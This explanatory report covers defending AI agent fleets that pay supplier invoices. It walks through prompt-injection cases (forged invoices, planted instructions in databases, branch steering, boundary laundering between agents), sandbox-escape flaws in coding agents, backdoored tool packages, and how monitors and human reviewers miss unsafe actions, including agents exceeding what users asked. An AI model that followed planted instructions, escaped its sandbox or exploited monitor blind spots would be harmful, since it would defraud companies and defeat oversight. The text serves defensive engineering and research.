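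OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example. The bank's rules are closest to the payment, and they also cover payments from agents that nobody listed. But the bank has little information about the task, so it can't distinguish a routine bill from a subscription renewal with the same vendor. The gateway can if the token specifies the invoice, so the manufacturer needs both the bank's rules and the gateway.

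The sandbox and the network exit restrict an agent that tries to bypass the gateway. If the payer could run shell commands and connect to any address, it might find a bank key in a file and call the bank directly. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls. The payer needs to connect only to the gateway and the model provider, so its exit rule can allow only those two destinations. A research agent that browses the web is much harder to confine this way.

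The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, that let the agent's output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. In another coding agent, Cursor, an attacker could alter the environment so that approved commands such as "git branch" ran the attacker's code. The list of approved commands made this attack easier, because Cursor ran anything on it without the user's confirmation.

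### Enforced limits and advisory checks

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews a request and recommends sending it to a person. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any wording in an invoice could change the outcome. No wording makes 12,000 less than 10,000, but different wording might get past a classifier, even one connected to an automatic block. Filters and model training used alone keep failing against attackers who can adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large red-teaming study that got some attacks past every frontier model it tested.

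According to Microsoft, most agents in production rely on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-made list of allowed actions, and neither is deterministic. But the list seems deterministic if ordinary software enforces it, because it then gives the same answer every time. Its weakness is that it usually checks which tool the agent calls, but not where the data in the call, such as an account number, came from.

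Advisory checks are still useful for cases that no rule anticipates. A reviewing model might detect that a payment to the document-signing company starts a new contract. The safest arrangement lets the model hold payments for the clerk to review but never release one that a rule has blocked. If an attacker manipulates the model, the rules still apply, and a false alarm takes only some of the clerk's time.

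### Separating planning from reading

Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. Another reads the outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), combines this pattern with checks on data, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. For an invoice, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the company's instruction to process new invoices, along with descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the invoice number and amount, finds the purchase order, and pays the account on file if the amounts match. Otherwise, the program sends the invoice to the clerk.
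2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step involves understanding the email, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model and stores the answer in a variable. The planning model never sees the answer.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether the company's policy allows that use.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can make the reading model return a wrong amount, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Outside data may still determine which branch of the program runs. For example, the program may pay the invoice if the amount matches.

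An attacker can exploit that remaining influence through what Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, they tested it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. An invoice fraudster can do something similar by copying the amount from a real purchase order, so that the program takes the branch that leads to payment. If the program also takes the account number from the invoice, it pays the fraudster without any change to its steps.

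### An email that changes a bank account

Information-flow control closes this gap. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reduces the method to three steps: labeling data as it arrives, carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call.

An integrity label can be T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When software combines values, the result is trusted only if every input is:

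T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ (join) stands for combining two labels. Summarising an untrusted email therefore gives an untrusted summary, however official it sounds.

Suppose the manufacturer's policy requires a trusted account and a trusted amount for every payment, but accepts untrusted text as the payment reference. The fraudster's invoice would give the interpreter these values:

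| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number 2291 | Email | U |
| Amount of 7,400 euros | Email | U |
| Fraudster's bank account | Email | U |
| Amount of 7,400 euros | Purchase order | T |
| Supplier's bank account | Supplier file | T |

If the agent tries to pay the account from the email, the interpreter blocks the payment because the account number is labeled untrusted. A more convincing email wouldn't help the fraudster, since the check uses only the label. The agent can pay the account on file, with the amount taken from the purchase order and the invoice number included as a reference.

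The fraudster might then try to get the new account into the supplier file. If agents can write to the file and the software labels everything in it as trusted, the fraud succeeds in two steps. The tool that edits the file therefore needs the same rule as the payment tool. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar attack. On Monday, a user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. The paper's system stores each value with its label, so the account is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday.

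Suppliers sometimes change banks. Once the clerk has confirmed the new account by phone and entered it, the software can label it as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement.

A harder problem is that the decision to pay also depends on the email, since the payment happens only if an invoice arrives and its amount matches. SPA gives every action inside a branch the label of the condition that led to it, so under a strict policy it would block even the correct payment to the account on file.

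*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Labels in FIDES, a Microsoft system, can also record a value's data type. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy can let it influence a payment while refusing free text. The manufacturer could accept a yes-or-no answer on whether an untrusted invoice matches the purchase order. A fraudster could then trigger a payment of the right amount to the real supplier, perhaps before delivery, but couldn't redirect it.

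Labels can protect confidential data as well, by listing who may read each value. Suppose an agent drafts a message using one document that the clerk and supplier A may read and another that the clerk and supplier B may read. Only the clerk may read the result:

{clerk, A} ∩ {clerk, B} = {clerk}

The software would block the agent from sending it to either supplier, even if no attacker was involved and the agent had mixed up two price lists.

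### When one agent instructs another

These protections can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the agent that queried the database both followed their original plans. But the coordinator inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

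The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a tool returning untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. For example, the coordinator could send the payer the instruction "pay the attached invoice" and put the amount and account, with their labels, in the data part. The interpreter enforces the split, so a hijacked model can't ignore it.

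The proof that this works covers only agents arranged as a tree, in which each sub-agent takes instructions from one coordinator. The invoice fleet is arranged this way, but the proof would not cover a shared store of notes or a supplier's agent connected through A2A.

### Security gained and work lost

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, with attacks planted in the data the agents read. MultiAgentDojo splits the same tasks among several agents. AssetOpsBench has agents work together on industrial equipment data, and its results here cover only completed work. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without the protection to the result with it.

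| Protection | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | Banking: 98.8% → 52.5% |
| SPA's label checks | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo (attacks) and AssetOpsBench (tasks), average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
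| Multi-CaMeL | The same | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer |

Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks after removing a few cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a reasonable test of whether enforcement works, but a company has to guess in advance which fields an attacker will use. Multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks on each model, which is statistically compatible with up to 0.4 per cent of such attacks succeeding. Its design is stronger evidence, because it prevents outside text from adding steps, provided that the interpreter has no gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter, which theirs extends, can miss some cases where an untrusted condition affects a value.

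In SPA's results, separating planning from reading was enough by itself to limit successful attacks to 4 of 949 attempts. The label checks stopped those four but also cut completed tasks by 24 percentage points. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, though all four were on banking tasks, and those may be the attacks that matter most to a company whose agents move money.

Many of the lost tasks were ones the policies were meant to block. Several banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. In SPA, about 53 per cent of runs stopped at the label check, usually because an agent tried to use untrusted data in a sensitive action. FIDES still did better than an ordinary agent with policies added, which completed only 37.5 per cent of the banking tasks.

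Other tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The coordinator treated these as the right records because its program had no step to compare the dates. An invoice program would need a similar check that a purchase order belongs to the right supplier and year.

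Stronger models lose less performance to these protections because they plan better. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 lost 13.4 points on average with CaMeL in each agent, and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. But the benefit of the protections is also harder to measure with stronger models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without any of them, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that it might not resist stronger, adaptive attacks.

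The protection reduces performance much more when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for this and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent kept 57 per cent of the unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked, but only 28 per cent with a single attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to payments, because a company can't send money five times and keep the best result. It is also hard to write a policy for clicks at a screen position, since the same click could pay an invoice or delete one. The manufacturer should therefore connect the payer to the bank's payment interface rather than its website, because each request to the interface has a separate field for the account.

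Companies can already try some of this. Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework and published a gateway that labels data from MCP servers that don't label their own. Support in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent is experimental and covers only some tools. For each tool connected to the gateway, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. This is manageable for the invoice fleet because it uses few tools. Most of the tasks that labels would block, such as changing a bank account, should go to the clerk anyway.

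### Harmless tools in dangerous combinations

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that can read a company's private code and post comments in public. An outsider opens a public request asking for details of the private project, and the agent posts them, using only tools it is authorized to use.

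Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers three similar but broader properties: handling untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or send information out. An agent may have any two without a person's approval, but needs approval if it has all three. A single agent that read suppliers' invoices and paid them would have all three. The rule is easy to apply to one agent, but checking agents separately misses combinations that form when they pass data to each other. If one agent reads the invoices and another pays them, each may seem to have only two of the properties, although a forged invoice can still lead to a payment.

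The manufacturer's payer has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It can read the payment history, it receives text that began in suppliers' emails, and every payment carries a reference that the recipient can read. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could try to get the payer to send it another supplier's prices in the reference of a small payment. The gateway can prevent this if it, rather than the payer, fills in the reference with a number in a fixed format.

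OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to test by hand. A company can instead mark which tools read private data, which bring in outside text and which send anything out, then trace the routes that connect all three across the fleet.

The manufacturer could test a route by adding a fake supplier with a distinctive price to its files and sending in an invoice that asks for that price. Its engineers would then look for the price in outgoing emails, web requests and payment references. They should repeat the test with the model replaced by a script that makes the worst sequence of calls they can think of. If a model happens to refuse the planted request, the engineers learn little about whether the limits would have held.

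A company can sometimes block a combination of actions without removing a tool. A policy based on information-flow labels lets Microsoft's coding agent work freely on public projects or on private ones, and stops it from posting publicly only after it has read both untrusted and private material in the same session.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool can change after a company has tested it. Help Net Security, reporting on OWASP's review, describes the postmark-mcp package as the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in real use. Its first fifteen versions were clean, and then a single added line sent data out. A company that had reviewed all fifteen would have found nothing wrong, and an automatic update would then have installed the harmful line.

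OpenAI advises companies to treat tools as a supply chain. A registry lists each approved tool with its owner, its origin, the agents that may use it and what it is supposed to do. The gateway refuses any tool that isn't in the registry. If an update adds an action, such as writing to a system the tool could previously only read, the new action stays blocked until the owner reviews it. The company also needs a quick way to switch off a tool that turns out to be harmful.

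Comparing the listed actions might not have caught postmark-mcp, because one extra line of code can send data out without adding an action. The registry should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the reviewed version, so that the tool is blocked if its code changes at all. This works only for software the company runs itself. A vendor can change a tool on its own servers without sending the company new code, so the main protection there is to limit what data the tool receives.

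Changes to a tool's description need review too. Girrens and Wang note that the planning model usually reads the names and descriptions of available tools, so a malicious description can influence the plan before any tool runs. Separating planning from reading doesn't prevent this if the system treats descriptions as trusted. They tried hiding the descriptions and matching the plan to real tools later, but about three quarters of runs failed at the matching step. In runs without label checks, hiding the descriptions reduced completed tasks from 53.0 to 14.1 per cent. For now, it's more practical for the tool's owner to read each description as if it were an instruction to the agent.

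Reviewing every update is often impossible. Seven of the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey release new versions at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. The manufacturer could install updates once a month instead, with a faster process for urgent security fixes.

Waiting before installing a new version also gives others time to discover problems in it. In March 2026, an automated attack program published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to models. They were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A company that waited even two days would have avoided them. Waiting is less reliable against changes that could go unnoticed for longer, like the one in postmark-mcp.

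The manufacturer can reduce the work by using few outside tools. The payer needs only a connection to the payment gateway. The company's own developers can write that connection, but the software libraries they use still need the same version checks.

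## What can people and monitors check when agents outnumber them?

Several of the limits described so far leave the hard cases to the clerk, including discrepancies, large payments, changed bank accounts and new contracts. With five agents, that may mean a few decisions a day. Suppose the manufacturer adds agents in purchasing, sales and maintenance until it runs 200, and each takes 50 actions a day. If 2 per cent of those actions go to a person, and each decision takes three minutes, the daily workload is

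200 × 50 × 0.02 = 200 decisions

200 × 3 minutes = 10 hours

Ten hours of review a day is already too much for one person. If the fleet grows tenfold, to 2,000 agents, people would have to make 2,000 decisions a day, which would take 100 hours and require 13 full-time reviewers. To keep the workload at ten hours, the company would have to send people only 0.2 per cent of actions or limit each decision to 18 seconds.

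### How carefully people check

People often decide in about 18 seconds, but they miss a lot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Their main example is an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

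| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

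More information helped but doubled the review time. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain because it rests on only 39 and 29 unsafe approvals, each out of 120. At 33 seconds a decision, a fleet of 2,000 agents would need 18 hours of review a day, and about a quarter of the unsafe requests would still go through.

Unsafe requests are much rarer at work than in this experiment, which probably makes them harder to notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to working conditions. Each of 1,053 paid testers did a coding task with Claude Code, during which a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects,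 so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because that approval rate would be right if 97 per cent of the requests were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, which is more worrying. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as the command "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script does.

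An Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. On its own staff's projects, Anthropic found that interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in four months, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

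*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Both explanations could be true of different users. But someone has to be watching to intervene when something goes wrong, and a clerk can't watch 200 agents. Developers can also undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their code, whereas the clerk may not get a payment back.

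### Approving fewer things

A company can avoid reviewing every action by sorting actions according to how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The manufacturer could forbid agents to edit the supplier list, let them read purchase orders, and have the clerk review any payment that creates a contract. The scheme lets through miscategorized actions and harmless-looking steps that add up to something forbidden, like the auditor's file.

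Sorting actions by consequence also works badly if the company leaves too many rules undecided. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of these unrequested actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising, so the size of the gap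 is less certain than it looks.

People can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, but users do seem to read the plans. Approving a plan also covers anything the plan doesn't specify. A clerk who approves "pay invoices that match a purchase order" doesn't see which bank account a forged invoice lists. The agent may also depart from the plan later, unless software holds it to the approved steps, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

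With sampling, the agents act first and a person checks a random share of the results. If the sample covers a share *s* of payments, the chance of finding at least one of *k* bad ones is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If the clerk checks 2 per cent of invoices, they have an 18 per cent chance of catching a supplier that overcharges on ten. The chance passes 50 per cent only at the 35th bad invoice, even if the clerk recognises every bad invoice in the sample. Sampling is therefore useful for repeated mistakes that the company can reverse, but it does little against a single transfer to a fraudster.

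OpenAI recommends granting an agent extra authority for a limited time rather than permanently. For instance, the clerk might let the payer handle a new supplier's invoices until noon. Until then, every invoice the grant covers goes through, including fraudulent ones, so the grant needs a spending limit as well as a deadline. A "don't ask again" button creates a broader grant that can outlast the task. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have clicked it for shell commands or have used the mode that skips prompts.

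### What a monitor needs to record

All four methods leave most actions unreviewed when they happen, so the company also needs automated monitoring. Monitoring depends on telemetry, the records that software produces as agents work. OpenAI's minimum list of telemetry includes the six items below, shown for one payment.

| Item | Example | What the company can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | The clerk, through the 8:00 grant | Who authorised the work |
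| Agent | Payer | Which agent to stop |
| Task | Invoice 2291 | Whether the work called for this payment |
| Action | Pay 7,400 euros | What the agent tried to do |
| Destination | The steel supplier's account on file | Where the money was meant to go |
| Effect | The bank confirms the payment | Whether the money left |

OpenAI also wants a record of approvals and whether an enforcement point allowed the action. If a payer keeps requesting payments that the gateway refuses, the company hasn't lost any money yet, but someone should find out why the requests continue. Text that the agent read can help explain its behaviour but may contain personal or confidential data, so OpenAI advises redacting it or keeping only what the investigation needs.

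The records should come from the gateway, the bank and other systems the agent doesn't control, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor this way. It records every tool call and tracks each file's sources, so it can detect that the auditor's file contains raw invoice rows. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. If part of a file's history is missing, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of assuming the file is safe.

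### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, such as which tools it uses and how often, so that software can flag departures. Suppose the checker opens an average of 80 supplier files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm goes off at 110 files, three standard deviations above the average. If a hidden instruction makes the checker open 20 extra files while it works on one invoice, the day's total is about 100 and the alarm doesn't go off. It does go off at the end of the quarter, when 120 genuine invoices arrive in a day.

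Counting files per invoice solves both problems, since the normal number is one. The software can do this only if each record includes the task, and many ordinary access logs omit it.

Baselines have limits that better measurement won't remove. A new model may do the same work in a different order, which makes the old baseline useless as soon as the company upgrades. If an agent was already misbehaving when the company measured it, the software will treat the misbehaviour as normal. A payment on a well-forged invoice may look normal in the records.

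### Guardian agents

A guardian agent evaluates other agents' requests and can allow or block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the best-documented examples, the automated check in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a second pass reasons through the case. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

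When one agent delegates to another, the sub-agent receives the coordinator's instruction in place of a user's message, so even a task that nobody requested looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts. A second check reviews what the sub-agent did before its result goes back. If this check finds a problem, the coordinator still gets the result, with a warning attached. For payments, holding the result for the clerk would be safer.

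A guardian that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command does. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy, gives a language model a report of the effects, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. On a benchmark of risky coding tasks, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8 per cent of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the others.

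Caper can't do this for a bank transfer, because restoring a copy of a computer doesn't bring money back. It therefore blocks outside connections during the trial run. Before a payment is made, the manufacturer's gateway could instead work out who would receive the money, what the new account balance would be and whether the supplier has already been paid for the same invoice, and give those facts to the guardian.

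### A thousand alarms for nine real ones

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only nine of the 1,009 alarms are real, and the monitor has missed one harmful action. The 200-agent fleet takes 100 days to perform a million actions, so it produces about ten alarms a day, or half an hour's work at three minutes each. A fleet of 2,000 agents would produce about 100 a day, or five hours' work. The reviewer also has to stay alert through about 111 false alarms for every real one. Reviewers no better than Anthropic's testers would recognise only about one of the nine real alarms, though giving the reasons for each alarm should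 help.

Anthropic's published rates are worse than these invented ones. Its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. At the published rates, a million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms and eight real ones. That many false alarms is workable in Claude Code, where the agent usually just tries again without involving anyone, but not in a company that sends every alarm to a person.

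The next table shows what would happen to the original 1,009 alarms under different improvements.

| Change | Alarms | Real ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 9 |
| The monitor detects every harmful action | 1,010 | 10 |
| It wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless actions | 109 | 9 |
| A second check reviews each alarm | 55 | 8 |
| The monitor covers only 10,000 payments, which include all ten harmful actions | 19 | 9 |

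The second check in the table is as selective as the second pass in Claude Code, which removed about 95 per cent of false alarms and 11 per cent of real ones. A company may not get the same result, because the false alarms that get through a strict first check are probably harder to dismiss. Watching only payments gives the best ratio, but it depends on knowing where the harm will occur and would miss an agent that leaks price lists.

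### Can an AI monitor be trusted?

The strongest argument for AI monitors is that they can check every action and don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work.

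Adding a person to the monitor helped only a little. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, or 5 per cent. Their overall refusal rate was 13.6 per cent, so people tended to miss the same commands as the monitor. In Yan's study, one group decided only on actions that a model had referred to them. The model referred all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. Some were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a monitor that flags every excessive action doesn't protect a company if the person who receives the warning approves the action.

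Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the agents they check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. An agent that goes too far often misreads its instructions in the same way. Running the monitor on a different model may reduce this overlap, as it may for the checker and the payer, but the human testers' results suggest that some dangers are hard for almost anyone to spot.

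A monitor that reads everything the agent reads is exposed to the same hidden instructions. Anthropic therefore removes tool results from the classifier's input, along with the agent's own explanations, which might sway the classifier's decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. The manufacturer could solve this by giving its monitor a few fixed facts from the gateway, such as whether the account is the one on file, but no text from the invoice.

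Strengthening a monitor makes it harder, but not impossible, for attackers to design actions that get past it. Anthropic says its check doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and a payment system surely qualifies.

The manufacturer can measure how well its reviewers and monitors work by planting test requests, as Anthropic did. Its engineers could add a few dangerous-looking requests to the clerk's queue each week and make sure that approving one has no effect. If the clerk refuses 40 out of 50, the true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. Comparing results from early and late in the day would show whether fatigue matters. The engineers should also send the same requests through the monitor, because any that the clerk and monitor both approve need a fixed rule.

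## How does a company stop its agents, undo their actions and trace what happened?

Suppose a monitor reports that the checker, which normally opens one supplier file per invoice, is opening two a second. An engineer shuts it down. But the token it used is valid for another 15 minutes, and an attacker who has copied the token, along with any private key it requires, can continue from another machine. At the same rate, that allows

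2 × 60 × 15 = 1,800

further actions, enough to copy 1,800 supplier files. Even without an attacker, the platform may restart the checker automatically with the same permissions.

OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave tokens valid at other services, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the engineer cancels the payer's token just after the bank has accepted a payment, the payment still goes through. A script deleting files on its own machine may not need a token, so revoking credentials may not stop it.

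Sub-agents can keep running after both measures. The payer is a separate program, so it can finish its last instruction after the engineer has shut down the coordinator. It also has its own token, which may still work after she cancels the coordinator's. Other work may be waiting in a queue or in a job scheduled to start an hour later.

OpenAI wants companies that have had a compromise to stop issuing credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to every service that accepts the tokens. They should then check that the delegated work has ended. For the invoice fleet, the quickest first step is probably to close the payment gateway, because the agents can't reach the bank any other way.

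### Cancelling a chain of tokens

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued it, so they can keep accepting a token after someone has cancelled it. How long they accept it depends on how cancellations are sent to them.

| How the service learns of a cancellation | Further actions at two a second |
|---|---|
| It doesn't, and the token has 15 minutes left | 1,800 |
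| It doesn't, and the token has 5 minutes left | 600 |
| It downloads a list of cancelled tokens every minute | Up to 120 |
| It asks the token service before each action | Only those already under way |

Asking every time is the safest method, but all work then stops if the token service fails.

In a delegation chain, a token should work only if nobody has cancelled it or any token above it:

valid(*i*) = not cancelled(*i*) and valid(*i* − 1)

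Suppose the clerk cancels the morning's grant at 9:32. The token service refuses the coordinator's next request, because the coordinator's authority came from that grant. But the payer already has a token for 7,400 euros that expires at 9:35, and a gateway that checks only signatures and expiry times will accept it for three more minutes. The coordinator may have obtained five such tokens, worth 37,000 euros, without exceeding its total. To block them, the gateway has to look up the whole chain. The manufacturer would probably have to build that lookup itself, since Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that makes revocation take effect promptly everywhere.

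A chain of delegated authority is harder to cancel when it crosses into another company. If a supplier's agent passes its authority to other agents, the manufacturer may not know that those agents exist. The main protection is then to have the authority expire quickly.

### Changing authority without cancelling it

Cancelling a token removes all of its permissions at once. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose leaving the token in place and changing what it permits as the condition of the agents in the chain changes. An agent's delegated authority, D, is the most it may ever do through that chain. Its effective authority, E, is what it may do now:

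E = D ∩ C ∩ K

C is the set of actions allowed by the containment mode (normal, restricted or "jail") of the affected branch of work. K is the set that the company's policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it. Software outside the model computes E for each request. Because E is an intersection, a report can remove permissions but cannot add any beyond D.

A change in an agent's condition can affect agents further down or up the chain. The table applies Khan and Syed's worked cases to a chain that runs from the clerk through the coordinator to the payer. Under the policy in this example, the coordinator's condition matters for making payments but not for reading the payment history.

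| Situation | What the payer may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and pay |
| A monitor reports that the coordinator is degraded | Read only |
| The coordinator's status is missing or too old | Read only |
| The payer takes in a malicious instruction while handling one invoice | No payment on that invoice; other invoices continue |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | Read and pay |
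| The payment exceeds the original grant | No payment, whatever the agents' condition |

When the payer receives the malicious instruction, the software also reassesses the coordinator's work on that invoice but doesn't treat the whole coordinator as compromised. In the real fleet, though, the instruction would more likely enter through the reader and pass through the coordinator to the payer. The reader isn't above or below the payer in a delegation chain, so the manufacturer's policy would have to treat all work on one invoice as a single branch.

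The software never treats missing or stale information as normal, and by default it refuses any action that depends on it. The company has to decide how old a status may be. If the limit is a minute, an agent taking two actions a second could take 120 before its authority changes. If the limit is shorter than the usual gap between updates, the gateway will keep refusing legitimate payments. An attacker who can delay the updates can also stop all payments. Khan and Syed acknowledge that their rule may reduce availability.

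They claim five properties for the design:

- An agent never exceeds its delegated authority.
- A relevant change higher in the chain can block the next request lower down.
- Every action needs a new decision.
- Missing information leads to a refusal.
- Restricting one branch leaves unrelated branches alone.

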